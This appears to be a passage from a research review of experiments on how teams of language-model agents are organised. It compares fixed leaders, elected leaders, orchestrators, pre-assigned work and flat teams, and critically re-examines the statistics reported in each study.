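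In GPT-3.5 teams, by contrast, a leader raised the number of tokens sent per step by 11 per cent (*t* ≈ 3.1). These teams also finished faster with a leader, so their total barely changed, at about 5,560 tokens against 5,530 without one. The paper's introduction gives the increase in tokens per step under a leader as no more than 3 per cent, which fits the mixed team under GPT-4 but not the GPT-3.5 team. It is unclear why the two models differ. The GPT-4 agents may have had more useless talk to cut, since the flat GPT-4 team sent a quarter more tokens per step than the flat GPT-3.5 team.

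Communication per agent rose only slightly as teams grew. A flat team of three has three possible links and a flat team of five has ten, but the mixed flat teams went only from 54 to 98 tokens per step, or from 18 to just under 20 per agent. The agents evidently left most of the extra links unused. Guo and colleagues also built a team of nine, with Agent 1 as leader and two vice leaders below it, and its messages formed a pyramid. The table has no step counts for that team, so it shows who talked to whom but not whether a pyramid works.

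### Permission to correct the leader

Permission to correct the leader cut the average from 54.70 to 50.70 steps with three GPT-4 agents, but raised it from 92.90 to 94.20 with three GPT-3.5 agents. The natural interpretation is that strong members use the permission well and weak ones don't, and Guo and colleagues present the results this way.

Neither difference is significant. For GPT-4, the paper reports *t* = 0.87 and *p* = 0.14, which don't match. The table gives *t* = 1.08, which corresponds to a one-sided *p* of 0.14, so the *t* of 0.87 is probably a misprint and the *p* correct. For GPT-3.5, the paper reports *t* = 0.27 and *p* = 0.40, but this test is for whether permission slows the team down, whereas the GPT-4 test is for whether it speeds the team up. The direction of the test seems to have followed the direction of the data, which removes the usual justification for a one-sided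 test.

Permission to correct the leader saved the GPT-4 team four steps and added 1.3 steps for the other model's team, but this 5.3-step difference could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 6.1 steps, so *t* is only 0.86. The results are compatible with permission helping both models equally, harming both, or doing nothing. With only 20 runs with permission and 20 without it, the experiment was too small to distinguish these possibilities. If permission really does save a GPT-4 team four steps, the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting that would require around 135 runs of each kind.

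In the mixed team, when GPT-4 led weaker members, the average was 73.30 steps without permission to correct the leader and 85.67 with it. When GPT-3.5 led a team with one stronger member, the average was 75.65 steps without permission and 72.33 with it. This pattern fits the condition for useful permission, since weak members are more likely to spoil a good leader's orders than to fix them. But both averages with permission are among those that fit three runs, and one run that took 30 steps longer would raise a three-run average by ten. The pattern is therefore weak evidence, though it is a good reason to do the experiment properly.

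Permission to correct the leader changed behaviour in the GPT-4 team. Its agents sent 16 per cent more tokens per step (*t* ≈ 3.2), but their total rose by only about 8 per cent because they finished sooner. In the GPT-3.5 team, communication rose by about 1 per cent, which is indistinguishable from no change. Those agents may have barely used the permission. If so, their result is not evidence that corrections by weak members do harm.

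The transcripts include both useful and harmful corrections. In one, the leader repeated an unnecessary instruction and Agent 2 pointed this out, which saved the team some walking. In another, the leader was confused about what Agent 3 was carrying, and Agent 3 corrected the leader and announced its own next move. In a harmful case from a GPT-3.5 team, the job called for two bottles of wine and the team had one. The leader correctly asked Agent 2 to look for the other, but Agent 2 objected that no more wine was needed.

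Guo and colleagues give examples but don't report how many of the leader's orders were wrong, or how often members challenged the wrong ones and the right ones. Without those totals, we can't tell whether permission helped because members caught mistakes. The researchers also planted no errors, so the number of chances to make a useful correction varied from run to run and is unknown. The GPT-4 team may even have gained without correcting anyone. Agents allowed to contradict the leader may also report more of what they see, and those reminders could help a leader with a 12-message memory.

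### Elections

The fastest GPT-4 team chose its own leader and changed it as the job went on. It needed 49.20 steps, against 54.70 under a fixed leader, and Guo and colleagues report *t* = 1.84 and a one-sided *p* below 0.05. It also needed 8.55 fewer steps than the flat team. They don't report that comparison, but the evidence for a difference is stronger there, with *t* = 2.32 and a two-sided *p* of about 0.03. Of all the differences in steps between 20-run teams of the same models, this one has the strongest statistical support.

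It also used by far the most tokens, about 6,640 in total. Communication took 135.03 tokens per step, double the flat team's 67.03 and two and a half times the fixed leader's. A fixed leader with correction permission was only 1.5 steps slower, a difference well within chance, and used less than half as many tokens in total, so elections are probably not worthwhile for anyone who pays by the token.

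It is also unclear whether the elections themselves caused the difference. Team members were explicitly told to follow the elected leader, but not the fixed one. The teams also differed greatly in how much they talked, and some of their messages presumably carried useful information about the cupcake. Testing a flat team encouraged to send twice as many messages, or a team told to follow its fixed leader's orders, would have helped separate these explanations.

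The votes give little reason to trust the agents' choice of leader. Elections took place about every nine steps, with the agents working from the latest 12 messages. Some agents gave sensible reasons, such as that Agent 2 had just found a necessary item. For most votes, the researchers could not tell whether the choice reflected reasoning or was effectively random. In one election, Agent 2 nominated Agent 1 for being the first to propose a search strategy, though Agent 1 had proposed nothing. If leaders chosen this way are better than a fixed one, the benefit may come from rotating the role or from the leader being whoever found something recently, rather than from the agents' skill at identifying good leaders.

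The agents were not eager to lead. Over the whole task, they voted for others about five times as often as they nominated themselves. In the election printed in the paper, Agent 1 withdrew once Agent 3 backed Agent 2, and the winner planned to nominate another agent the next time. GPT-3.5 agents ignored the demand for an election. The researchers attribute this to OpenAI's alignment training, but that explanation is a guess.

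Newer models can be just as agreeable. One example comes from the AI Village, a long-running project in which models from several companies work together. According to AI Digest's log, a DeepSeek model won a vote to confirm it as leader by nine to nil on day 283, and its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for it. This is only one anecdote, but when agents readily give way to each other, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that they have picked the right leader. Such agents would also be poor at correcting the leader afterwards.

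### Human leaders, and what leading agents write

Three people each took the place of the leading agent in a team with two GPT-4 agents. These teams finished in fewer steps and communicated less than teams led by GPT-4. The paper calls human leaders much better at coordination and adds that this is unsurprising. That may well have been true in 2024, but three runs are again very few. The leader, Agent 1, also walks around the house, opens cupboards and carries things, so the people may have helped by searching better rather than by giving better orders.

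Guo and colleagues had a separate GPT-4 label the mixed team's messages to see how leadership changed the agents' conversation. A message could be labelled as sharing information, "leadership & assistance", requesting guidance, or several of these. A person also labelled 20 messages, and GPT-4 agreed with that person on 55 of the 60 yes-or-no labels, three per message.

Even in the flat team, leadership and assistance made up about half or more of the behaviour that GPT-4 labelled. The agents all gave one another orders, and fewer than 10 per cent of messages asked for guidance. Once a team had a leader, that agent's share of leadership messages rose above 60 per cent. The other agents changed more, giving fewer orders and using more of their messages to report and ask questions. This happened whether GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 led, and it fits the hope that a leader would reduce conflicting instructions.

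The 60 per cent covers more than orders, though, because the category also includes requests for help and corrections. A follower that tells the leader "the juice is already on the table" can get the same label as a leader that sends a follower to the kitchen. A separate label for corrections would have shown at least roughly how often members used their permission to correct the leader.

### A search for better organisation prompts

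Guo and colleagues automated the search for better one-sentence organisation prompts with a procedure they call Criticize-Reflect, which adds two language models outside the team. After a run, a critic reads the full record of messages and actions, summarises the important steps, lists each agent's problems and ranks the agents as leaders. The paper calls the second model the coordinator, though it doesn't direct the agents during the run. It reads the critique, the number of steps, the communication cost and the results of earlier prompts, then drafts three new prompts and picks one for the next run. Each prompt has to specify who communicates with whom and name the leader, if there is one.

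In one of the critic's reports, a team with two appointed leaders behaved much like a flat one. Agent 2 was the main leader and Agent 1 the secondary leader. According to the critic, Agent 2 often stayed silent and gave no clear instructions, and Agent 1 distributed the tasks badly. Agent 3 had no leading role but took the initiative and found most of the items, and the critic ranked it first. By steps 28 to 31, all three agents were telling each other which containers to check.

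The search started from the plain leader sentence and produced different structures for different teams, including a chain in which messages pass along a line, a team with two leaders, and a team whose leadership moves between agents during the job. The new prompts reduced the steps taken by three GPT-3.5 agents (*t* = 1.73, one-sided *p* below 0.05), but they communicated slightly more. The improvement fell just short of significance for three GPT-4 agents (*t* = 1.56, *p* = 0.06) and was negligible for the mixed team (*t* = 0.32, *p* = 0.38), though both teams communicated less.

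The critic seems to have been necessary. Without it, the coordinator had to process the whole record alone, and the teams did worse (*t* = 1.96, one-sided *p* below 0.05). The generated prompts became vague, with phrases about flexible networks and rotating roles that no agent could act on. One mentioned an Agent Z, which did not exist.

The search tested each new prompt in only one run, and the standard deviation between runs with the same prompt ranged from 9 to 22 steps. So a prompt that really saved five steps would often have looked worse than the one before it, and some of the elaborate structures may have survived because of a lucky run.

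A test on other chores partly addresses that worry. The researchers tried the prompt with moving leadership on six new tasks in the same simulated home, such as loading the dishwasher and preparing food, and compared it with a fixed GPT-4 leader. The new prompt was faster overall, with *t*(22) = 2.08. Of the eleven t-tests in the paper, this is the only one that would be significant at the 5 per cent level if it were two-sided, and only very narrowly. Nearly all of the benefit came from the three hard tasks, which usually take more than 60 steps. Each task had only two runs with each prompt, and the test treats all 24 runs as independent even though runs of the same task resemble each other.

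This modestly supports the idea that leadership should move between agents during a long job, and it agrees with the result for elections. However, the only comparison in the six-task test was with a fixed leader. The test didn't include a flat team or a team with permission to correct its leader.

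## Experiments on work that can be divided among agents

In the household experiment, having a leader cut the steps needed to find a few objects and carry them to a table by roughly 8 per cent. Later experiments used newer models and harder jobs, such as analysing companies or repairing software, and most of them measured the quality of the work. Dividing a job well can make a large difference, much larger than putting an agent in charge, which slowed the team down in the most direct test.

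### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator divides the task among three sub-agents, which cannot write to each other. It reads what they return and can set them to work again, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three equal agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer by consensus. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets the sub-agents exchange some messages directly. By these definitions, the household teams with a leader were hybrids, because all their members could talk to one another.

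The experiment used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which was GPT-5. Here are the average success rates, in per cent, on five of the six kinds of task (whole numbers are calculated from rounded percentage changes):

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
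| Office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |

The sixth kind, command-line jobs, went worse with an orchestrator (27.8 per cent) than with a single agent (34.4 per cent). That result and the one for software repair come from only 20 tasks per model.

Using a team improved results most in financial analysis. A single agent searched for merger news, then company filings, then other material, but did not search widely enough. In a centralised team, one sub-agent covered regulation and news, another covered filings, and a third covered the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. This raised the success rate by 81 per cent.

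In crafting, by contrast, all four kinds of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 per cent. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite onto the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one sub-agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third sub-agent had anything necessary to do.

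The last two columns show that centralised teams beat flat ones by 2.2 percentage points in financial analysis and 1.2 in software repair, but trailed them by 2.8 in web research, 4.3 in office tasks and 5.0 in crafting. Averaged over the five tasks, centralised teams scored 47.2 per cent and flat teams 48.9. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 48 per cent with either structure, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better in flat teams (50 against 44) and Gemini 3.0 Flash did better in led ones (48 against 40). On 100 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Overall, whether a team had an orchestrator mattered far less than whether the task suited a team at all.

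The comparison with a single agent is less fair than it looks. Kim and colleagues describe the token budgets as matched, at about 4,800 tokens per run, but their other figures suggest that the teams used far more tokens than the single agent. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Their figures for successes per thousand tokens imply that these teams used about 2.9, 3.1 and 4.8 times as many tokens as a single agent, respectively. A centralised team that only ties with a single agent is therefore much less efficient. The centralised and decentralised teams used similar amounts, so they can still be compared fairly with each other.

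Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They call this their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that. Their strictest statistical test accounts for the results coming from only six benchmarks. In that test, the coefficient for whether adding agents helps less as the single agent improves is not significant (*p* = 0.105). The coefficient that passes shows that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better, as one would expect. Their formula for choosing a design picks the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases, but for the three newer models it chose the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best.

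In a smaller test of who should lead, Kim and colleagues built centralised teams for web research, each combining a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong sub-agents scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with the reverse arrangement. Each gap could be due to chance, but all three go against the idea from the household experiment that the strongest model should lead.

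### Errors, and the trouble with a leader plus side conversations

Kim and colleagues report that errors are amplified 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones, 5.1 times in hybrids and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the run records, of how much extra work results when agents fail to coordinate. They don't refer to the number of wrong answers, since a single agent already fails more than half the time and no team could fail 17 times as often. It is odd that independent teams have the highest value, since they don't coordinate at all.

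A simpler measure is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Kim and colleagues' overall success rates give ratios of 1.18 for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid teams, 1.01 for centralised teams and 0.98 for decentralised teams, though they report the range as 1.1 to 1.3. By this measure, teams do somewhat worse when their agents work in isolation, and the three kinds of team whose agents communicate differ little.

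Single agents overlooked something already established, such as an earlier figure, at rates of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. The rate was 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. Contradictions were also more common in decentralised teams (11.5 per cent) than in centralised ones (9.1 per cent). An orchestrator that reads everyone's work seems to catch slightly more errors than equals do by debating, but centralised teams didn't have a higher success rate overall.

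Teams also make errors that a single agent cannot, such as misreading a message, giving two agents the same job, or working from different versions of the facts. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8 per cent in centralised teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrids.

Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid design's failure rate to the complexity of its protocol, without explaining further. The volume of messages can't be the reason, because runs in all three designs have about 11 messages (messages per turn multiplied by the number of turns). Hybrid runs have 1.6 times as many turns as centralised runs, which gives them more chances to go wrong, but their failure rate is nearly seven times as high.

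A more likely explanation is that both the orchestrator and the sub-agents can change a hybrid team's plan. For example, the orchestrator might ask one sub-agent to research a company's revenue and another its costs, and the two might then agree that the first will handle both. The orchestrator still has the old plan, so in the next round it may assign the costs again or wait for a report that nobody is writing. This conflict would not arise in a centralised team, where the sub-agents could not make such an agreement, or in a decentralised team, where every agent would see the agreement and there would be no separate plan for it to contradict. A hybrid team needs a rule for which message takes priority, and its sub-agents need to report side agreements to the leader. A prompt may not include either instruction.

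This is a weak reason to stop members from talking to each other. Hybrids succeeded about as often as centralised teams (45.2 against 46.3 per cent, *p* = 0.54) and were the best of the four kinds of team at both crafting and software repair. The figures for hybrids need some caution, because Kim and colleagues give the hybrid score on office tasks as about 62 per cent in one passage and 21 per cent in another.

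### Dividing the work before it starts

A good division of labour can help even when nobody is in charge. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents three coding jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and a program that draws an image. Each job had twenty subtasks and came in parallel, mixed and serial versions. Each team used only one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

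In the first experiment, a program gave each agent its subtasks in advance. In the second, the agents chose subtasks for themselves and discussed who would do what. The median speed-up was 1.36 when the program assigned subtasks and 0.88 when the agents chose them, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent working alone. The gap appeared with all three models.

No agent led the pre-assigned teams. Their result shows how much a team can gain from a very good plan that takes no effort to make.

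When agents claimed their own work, two of them sometimes edited a file at the same moment, and one version silently replaced the other. Agents also sometimes rewrote a file that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or started a function before the code it depended on existed. The median number of failed tests during a run was 19, against 4 with pre-assignment. Agents that claimed their own work also sent more messages, especially in larger teams, and had more rounds in which they talked but completed nothing.

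Pre-assignment also had a drawback, because no agent could take over from a slow teammate. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the gap between the slowest agent's time and the average time in each round. The median gap was 2.64 seconds with pre-assignment and 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up any unfinished work. With pre-assignment, the gap was wider for mixed jobs (3.91 seconds) than for parallel ones (1.73 seconds), since one slow agent in a chain delays every agent after it. The pre-assigned teams were still faster overall.

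These results allow a rough estimate of how much time a leader could save. If a job takes one agent 60 minutes, the median speed-ups imply 44 minutes for a pre-assigned team and 68 for a self-organising one. A leading agent that divided the work as well as the program did could spend up to 24 minutes of the team's time on planning before the team lost its advantage over the self-organising one. That is a generous allowance, but the program had the answers in advance, so a leader may not plan as well.

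Pre-assigned teams also used fewer tokens than self-organising teams, whose token use rose with team size while their speed did not. Even pre-assigned teams were wasteful on serial jobs, averaging 5.8 times the tokens of a single agent for a speed-up of 1.13.

### A leader that directs other programmers

Some of the same researchers then tested an actual leader in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), which compared teams of one lead and four workers with teams of five equals. The tasks were to explore an unfamiliar dataset, fix eight bugs in a signal-processing library, and extend a text-processing library. They ran each structure 60 times, half with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and half with GPT-5.2.

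The lead's prompt told it to break down the work, assign it and check the results, but not to edit files. The workers did all the editing. This is nearly the reverse of an exclusive leader, since the actions listed in the lead's prompt were sending messages and running scripts. The workers' prompt told them to work on what the lead assigned and to contact it when they were blocked or needed clarification. It had no instructions for what to do if the lead was wrong.

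The experiment also included two teams in which a lead drew up a task graph, a list of subtasks showing which ones have to wait for others. The first team's graph was fixed once work began, while the second team, called LATTE, could keep changing its graph.

| | Lead and four workers | Five equals | Lead with fixed plan | Lead with adaptive plan (LATTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 70 | 74 | 58 | 80 |
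| Time (minutes) | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Tokens (thousands) | 379 | 419 | 297 | 148 |

Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues mainly compare LATTE with everything else, but comparing the first two columns tests leadership more directly. The led team took 59 per cent longer than the flat one, a difference of more than three standard errors, and was slower on all three jobs. Its accuracy was four points lower and its token use 10 per cent lower, but both differences could be due to chance.

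Much of the delay probably comes from the set-up. In every round, the workers waited for the lead to act first, while the five equals acted at once. The led team also had only four agents writing code. Losing one programmer in five would make perfectly divisible work take 25 per cent longer, so waiting and the lead's decisions would account for a good part of the 59 per cent.

The led team had fewer conflicts than the flat team, but this may be simply because it had four editors instead of five. Its agents overwrote earlier work 22.8 times per run, against 35.4 times in the flat team, and wrote to the same function simultaneously 8.5 times instead of 11.5. These are drops of 36 and 26 per cent. Four editors can form six pairs that might collide, while five can form ten, so the led team had 40 per cent fewer pairs. Testing a flat team of four would have shown whether the lead itself reduced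 conflicts.

The fixed plan is the closest any of these experiments comes to a leading agent assigning work in advance, but it did not reproduce the speed of Mieczkowski and colleagues' program. It took longer than the flat team on every job. Its accuracy depended on whether the lead could know the subtasks in advance. In the library job, where the instructions specified all the required functions, the fixed plan scored 40 per cent, compared with 27 for the flat team and 23 for the ordinary leader. In debugging, where fixing one bug can reveal another, it scored 44 per cent, compared with 100 for the flat team.

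LATTE also has a lead, so its success is not evidence that flat teams work better. The lead drafts the graph and can assign subtasks, but idle workers can claim any subtask that is ready and add new ones they discover. Only the lead can take a subtask away from a stalled worker, declare one finished without the worker's confirmation, or order a check by a second agent. Leads took work away from stalled agents in 36 per cent of runs and ordered checks in 19 per cent. Overwrites fell to 4.3 per run.

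LATTE and the fixed plan differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Still, the 22-point gap in accuracy is a good argument for letting a team revise its leader's plan. Workers made some of the revisions by adding to the plan, which is a mild form of correction because it fills a gap without contradicting an order. Most of the savings probably came from the graph, which showed each agent what was free, what was finished and what had to wait. The ordinary lead had to convey this in messages.

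### Naming a CEO in a swarm

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which far larger groups, of 10 to 80 agents, had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together, another listed the kinds of team to form, and a third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

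The prompts made little difference. Anthropic published no separate figures for the CEO swarms, so a modest effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The games were bad under every prompt, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves. If no swarm can make a decent game, we can't tell from the games' quality whether a CEO helps. The CEO's authority was also only nominal, because every agent kept its own machine and could write whatever code it liked.

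The choice of model had a much clearer effect. Eighty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 code changes and eighty Opus 4.6 agents submitted 980, but few of these changes reached the shared version of the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted by staying out of their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on the same files as their teammates and still got most of their changes accepted.

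In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with exactly the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Identical agents in identical situations tend to make the same first move, so something has to make them act differently. A leader might be useful for this, but a program that assigns each agent a number or staggers their start times could do it just as well.

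Flat swarms did well when the parts of a job didn't depend on each other. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects, choosing their own targets and discussing them on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a section of code in advance, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. Pre-assignment had no clear advantage, unlike in the coding jobs. Two agents looking for bugs in the same file waste some effort, but they don't break each other's work.

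### A fixed order instead of a leader

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that capable agents do better when they choose their own roles. In the centralised version, one agent read the task and gave each of the others a role, and they all worked at the same time. In the sequential version, agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read everything its predecessors had produced, then chose what to contribute or sat out. The tasks were synthetic business problems, such as planning a company's move to a new security system, and a language model graded the answers.

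With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the sequential version scored 14 per cent higher than the centralised one (0.875 against 0.767). The advantage was 12 per cent with DeepSeek v3.2 and with GLM-5. The scores come from a 16-point scale, on which the Claude teams were 1.7 points apart.

The title overstates the evidence. Dochkina also tested two flat arrangements in a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. In one, the agents announced their intended roles and then all worked at once. In the other, they saw only which roles each had taken in earlier tasks. These teams scored 0.510 and 0.503, while the team with a coordinator scored 0.640 and the sequential team 0.724. The team with a coordinator therefore scored about a quarter higher than the flat teams whose members acted simultaneously.

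Agents in the sequential team could read finished work, but the coordinator's team members could not because they all wrote at the same time. Dochkina gives much the same explanation, that completed outputs are better information than intentions, old habits or someone else's plan. So the experiment changed both who decides the roles and what each agent gets to read. Testing a coordinator's team whose members also worked in order would have separated the two effects. Such a team would probably have closed some of the gap.

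Taking turns is also slower, because sixteen agents must make sixteen model calls one after another, while a team with a coordinator finishes in the time of two. If all calls take equally long, taking turns takes eight times as long for a 14 per cent gain in quality.

Dochkina's finding that weaker models do better under rigid structure comes from a different test, in which eight agents either chose their roles or had fixed ones. Choosing roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Results from two models are weak evidence for a capability threshold. More importantly, giving agents fixed roles is different from giving them a leader. GLM-5, which did better with fixed roles, also did 11 per cent worse under a coordinator than in the sequential team. The weaker model benefited from having some decisions made in advance, but there is no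 sign that it benefited from another agent making them during the job.

### Between a leader and a flat team

If both extremes have drawbacks, a system between them may work better. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* tested 15 settings between a fully centralised and a fully decentralised system, with five agents all running the model Qwen3-Next-80B. At the centralised end, a controller planned the work, picked agents, reviewed their results and ordered more work if necessary. At the decentralised end, whichever agent held the question could answer it, split it or pass it on. The questions came from five reasoning tests, one of which appeared twice because the agents had learned from different practice material each time.

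In five of the six cases, the highest score came from a setting between full centralisation and full decentralisation. Neither extreme was better in general. On one set of logic and language puzzles, the decentralised system scored 95 per cent and the centralised one 22. On the mathematics problems of AIME, an American school competition, the centralised system scored 62 per cent and the decentralised one 48.

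These results do not by themselves show that authority should be shared, because the settings in between also differ from the extremes in how they handle the question. A coordinator splits it into pieces and sends each piece at random to the centralised or the decentralised system, whereas the extremes get the question whole. At the in-between setting closest to the centralised end, each piece has a 0.02 per cent chance of going to the decentralised system, so almost nothing about authority has changed, yet the score on the puzzles jumps from 22 to 75 per cent.

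The best settings also involve very little mixing. In two of the five cases, nearly every piece went to the centralised system, and in another, every piece went to the decentralised one. In a fourth, a half-and-half mixture tied with a setting that was almost purely centralised. A real mixture won outright only on AIME, by 66.7 per cent to 65.9, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. *Degrees of Freedom* warns that mixing may not have caused the gains. The experiment is better evidence for splitting up a question before solving it than for any particular balance between the two systems. Even the benefit of splitting is uncertain, because the method of combining the answers changed as well.

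How agents are grouped can affect their results even when who leads them stays the same. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure improved results by up to 13 percentage points, and which one was better depended on the task. In another test, they gave 23 very hard research problems in mathematics to GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35 per cent and a team of four solved 57 per cent. A system that first explored alternative ideas and then had a team check each promising answer solved 78 per cent.

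Lattimer and colleagues designed that last system to stop agents from settling too early on one line of reasoning, a danger that models of human teams also predict under a confident leader. The gain came from the order of the work, which people decided in advance. The rise from 57 to 78 per cent represents five more solutions on a set of 23 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

### How the results fit together

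Some of the disagreement between these experiments disappears once "centralised" has a definite meaning in each:

| Experiment | Who or what was central | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | An orchestrator that assigned and merged work, with no links between members | Ahead of flat teams on two kinds of task, behind on three |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | A program that assigned work in advance, with no leader | Speed-up of 1.36, against 0.88 for a flat team |
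| Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues | A lead that gave directions but was told not to edit | Similar accuracy to a flat team, 59 per cent slower |
| Anthropic | A CEO named in the prompt | Little difference |
| Dochkina | An agent that set roles once, at the start | Worse than taking turns, better than acting at once |
| *Degrees of Freedom* | A controller that planned and reviewed | Ahead of the decentralised system in three cases, level in one, behind in two |

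The only large gain in speed came from the arrangement without a leader. Teams with an agent in charge did about as well as flat teams or had mixed results, and in one case were clearly slower.

The structure of the task explains more. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator had its largest advantage over flat teams in financial analysis, which divides easily, and its largest disadvantage in crafting, which has to be done in order. Theory predicts differences in this direction, although they are only a few points. The coding experiments add a second condition, that someone can identify the parts before work starts. Several agents can fix separate bugs at once, but a lead that committed to a plan at the start did badly because it did not yet know all the work involved. It also matters whether agents can damage each other's work. Coding agents that share files need a way to reserve them, while agents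 searching for security flaws can mostly be left alone.

There is less evidence on model strength, and it doesn't support putting a strong model in charge of weak ones. In Kim and colleagues' mixed teams, the sub-agents' ability seemed to matter more than the orchestrator's. Results from Anthropic's swarms suggest that newer models are learning to avoid or resolve the conflicts that a leader is supposed to prevent. If so, a leader will be less useful for this kind of work as models improve, unless it also makes better decisions than the other members would.

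None of these experiments compared teams whose members were allowed to correct the leader with teams whose members were not. LATTE comes closest because its workers could add to the plan, but they were not told to challenge the lead, and the researchers planted no mistakes for them to find.

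## Experiments on questions with one right answer

A team has almost nothing to divide in a multiple-choice question, because every agent can read the whole question and answer it alone. A leader therefore can't save time by handing out parts of the job. It can help only by steering the discussion, for example by asking an agent to reconsider, or by choosing among the others' answers. The agents could instead answer separately and take a vote, which uses few tokens. If a leader doesn't produce more accurate answers than the vote, the leader's tokens are wasted.

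### Leaders with the last word

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) compared flat and hierarchical teams on four sets of questions. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Social IQa asks about people's motives and reactions, and Implicit Hate asks whether a post contains open hatred, veiled hatred or neither. The teams ran on four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

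The flat teams had three, five or seven agents. The agents answered separately, read one another's answers, revised their own over two to four rounds, and voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave each member an instruction, such as to look for counterexamples, then read the answers and sent back new instructions of under ten words. The leader alone chose the final answer, and its prompt allowed that answer to differ from the members' answers.

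Here are the scores in per cent, with the flat team first:

| Questions | DeepSeek | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 66 / 50 | 79 / 69 | 71 / 64 | 85 / 75 |
| StrategyQA | 61 / 55 | 67 / 51 | 63 / 57 | 61 / 52 |
| Social IQa | 49 / 42 | 54 / 44 | 52 / 45 | 68 / 54 |
| Implicit Hate | 38 / 32 | 44 / 39 | 36 / 41 | 49 / 42 |

Flat teams won 15 of the 16 comparisons. Muralidharan and colleagues report that flat teams had an average advantage of 5.26 points, although the scores in the table imply 8.2. When they tested each question set separately, they found a significant difference only for CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA.

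The hierarchical teams' lower scores may have been due to middle managers rather than leaders. Half of the hierarchical designs had one leader and three members. The other half had a leader, two managers and four members, with the managers passing instructions down. Teams with the extra layer scored about 22 points lower on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, 20 lower on Social IQa and 8 lower on Implicit Hate. If the hierarchical scores in the table are a plain average of the two designs, the teams with a single leader scored about 75, 65, 56 and 42 per cent on the four sets, while the flat teams averaged 75, 63, 56 and 42. On that assumption, having a single leader did not lower scores, and the whole gap came from adding managers.

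By the same arithmetic, the teams with managers scored 43 per cent on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing. Small models may have garbled the question or the answer format as it passed through more agents. That would be much less of a problem for current models.

The two structures also differed in ways other than authority. Members of a flat team saw each other's answers, while members of a led team saw only the leader's instructions. A vote also averages out the random mistakes of several agents, whereas a leader's final answer is one attempt by one agent. Agents in hierarchical teams expressed more confidence in their team, but this confidence was not a reliable guide to which structure was better.

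### Leaders that can only steer

Kwak, who co-wrote that comparison, later tested steering on its own. Three agents answered a question separately, and every kind of team started from the same recorded first answers. Every team also combined its agents' answers into a final answer in the same way, so a leader could change the result only through what it told the agents to do between those two steps.

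The leader can use five actions: explore, revise, justify, accept and synthesise. Kwak combined these into three styles borrowed from research on human managers:

- A transactional leader enforces a standard. It accepts every answer that matches the majority, tells the other agents to revise, and stops once two of the three agree.
- A transformational leader announces a shared goal and gives each agent a different line to explore. It delays the final answer while several plausible lines remain.
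- A situational leader looks at the state of the team. If the agents disagree, or if they agree for reasons that seem to conflict, it reopens the discussion. Otherwise it behaves like the transactional leader.

These leaders are rules in a program, not language models. The situational leader detects conflict partly by looking for words such as "however" and "unlikely". This makes the experiment easy to interpret, but it tests good rules for running a discussion more than an agent's ability to lead.

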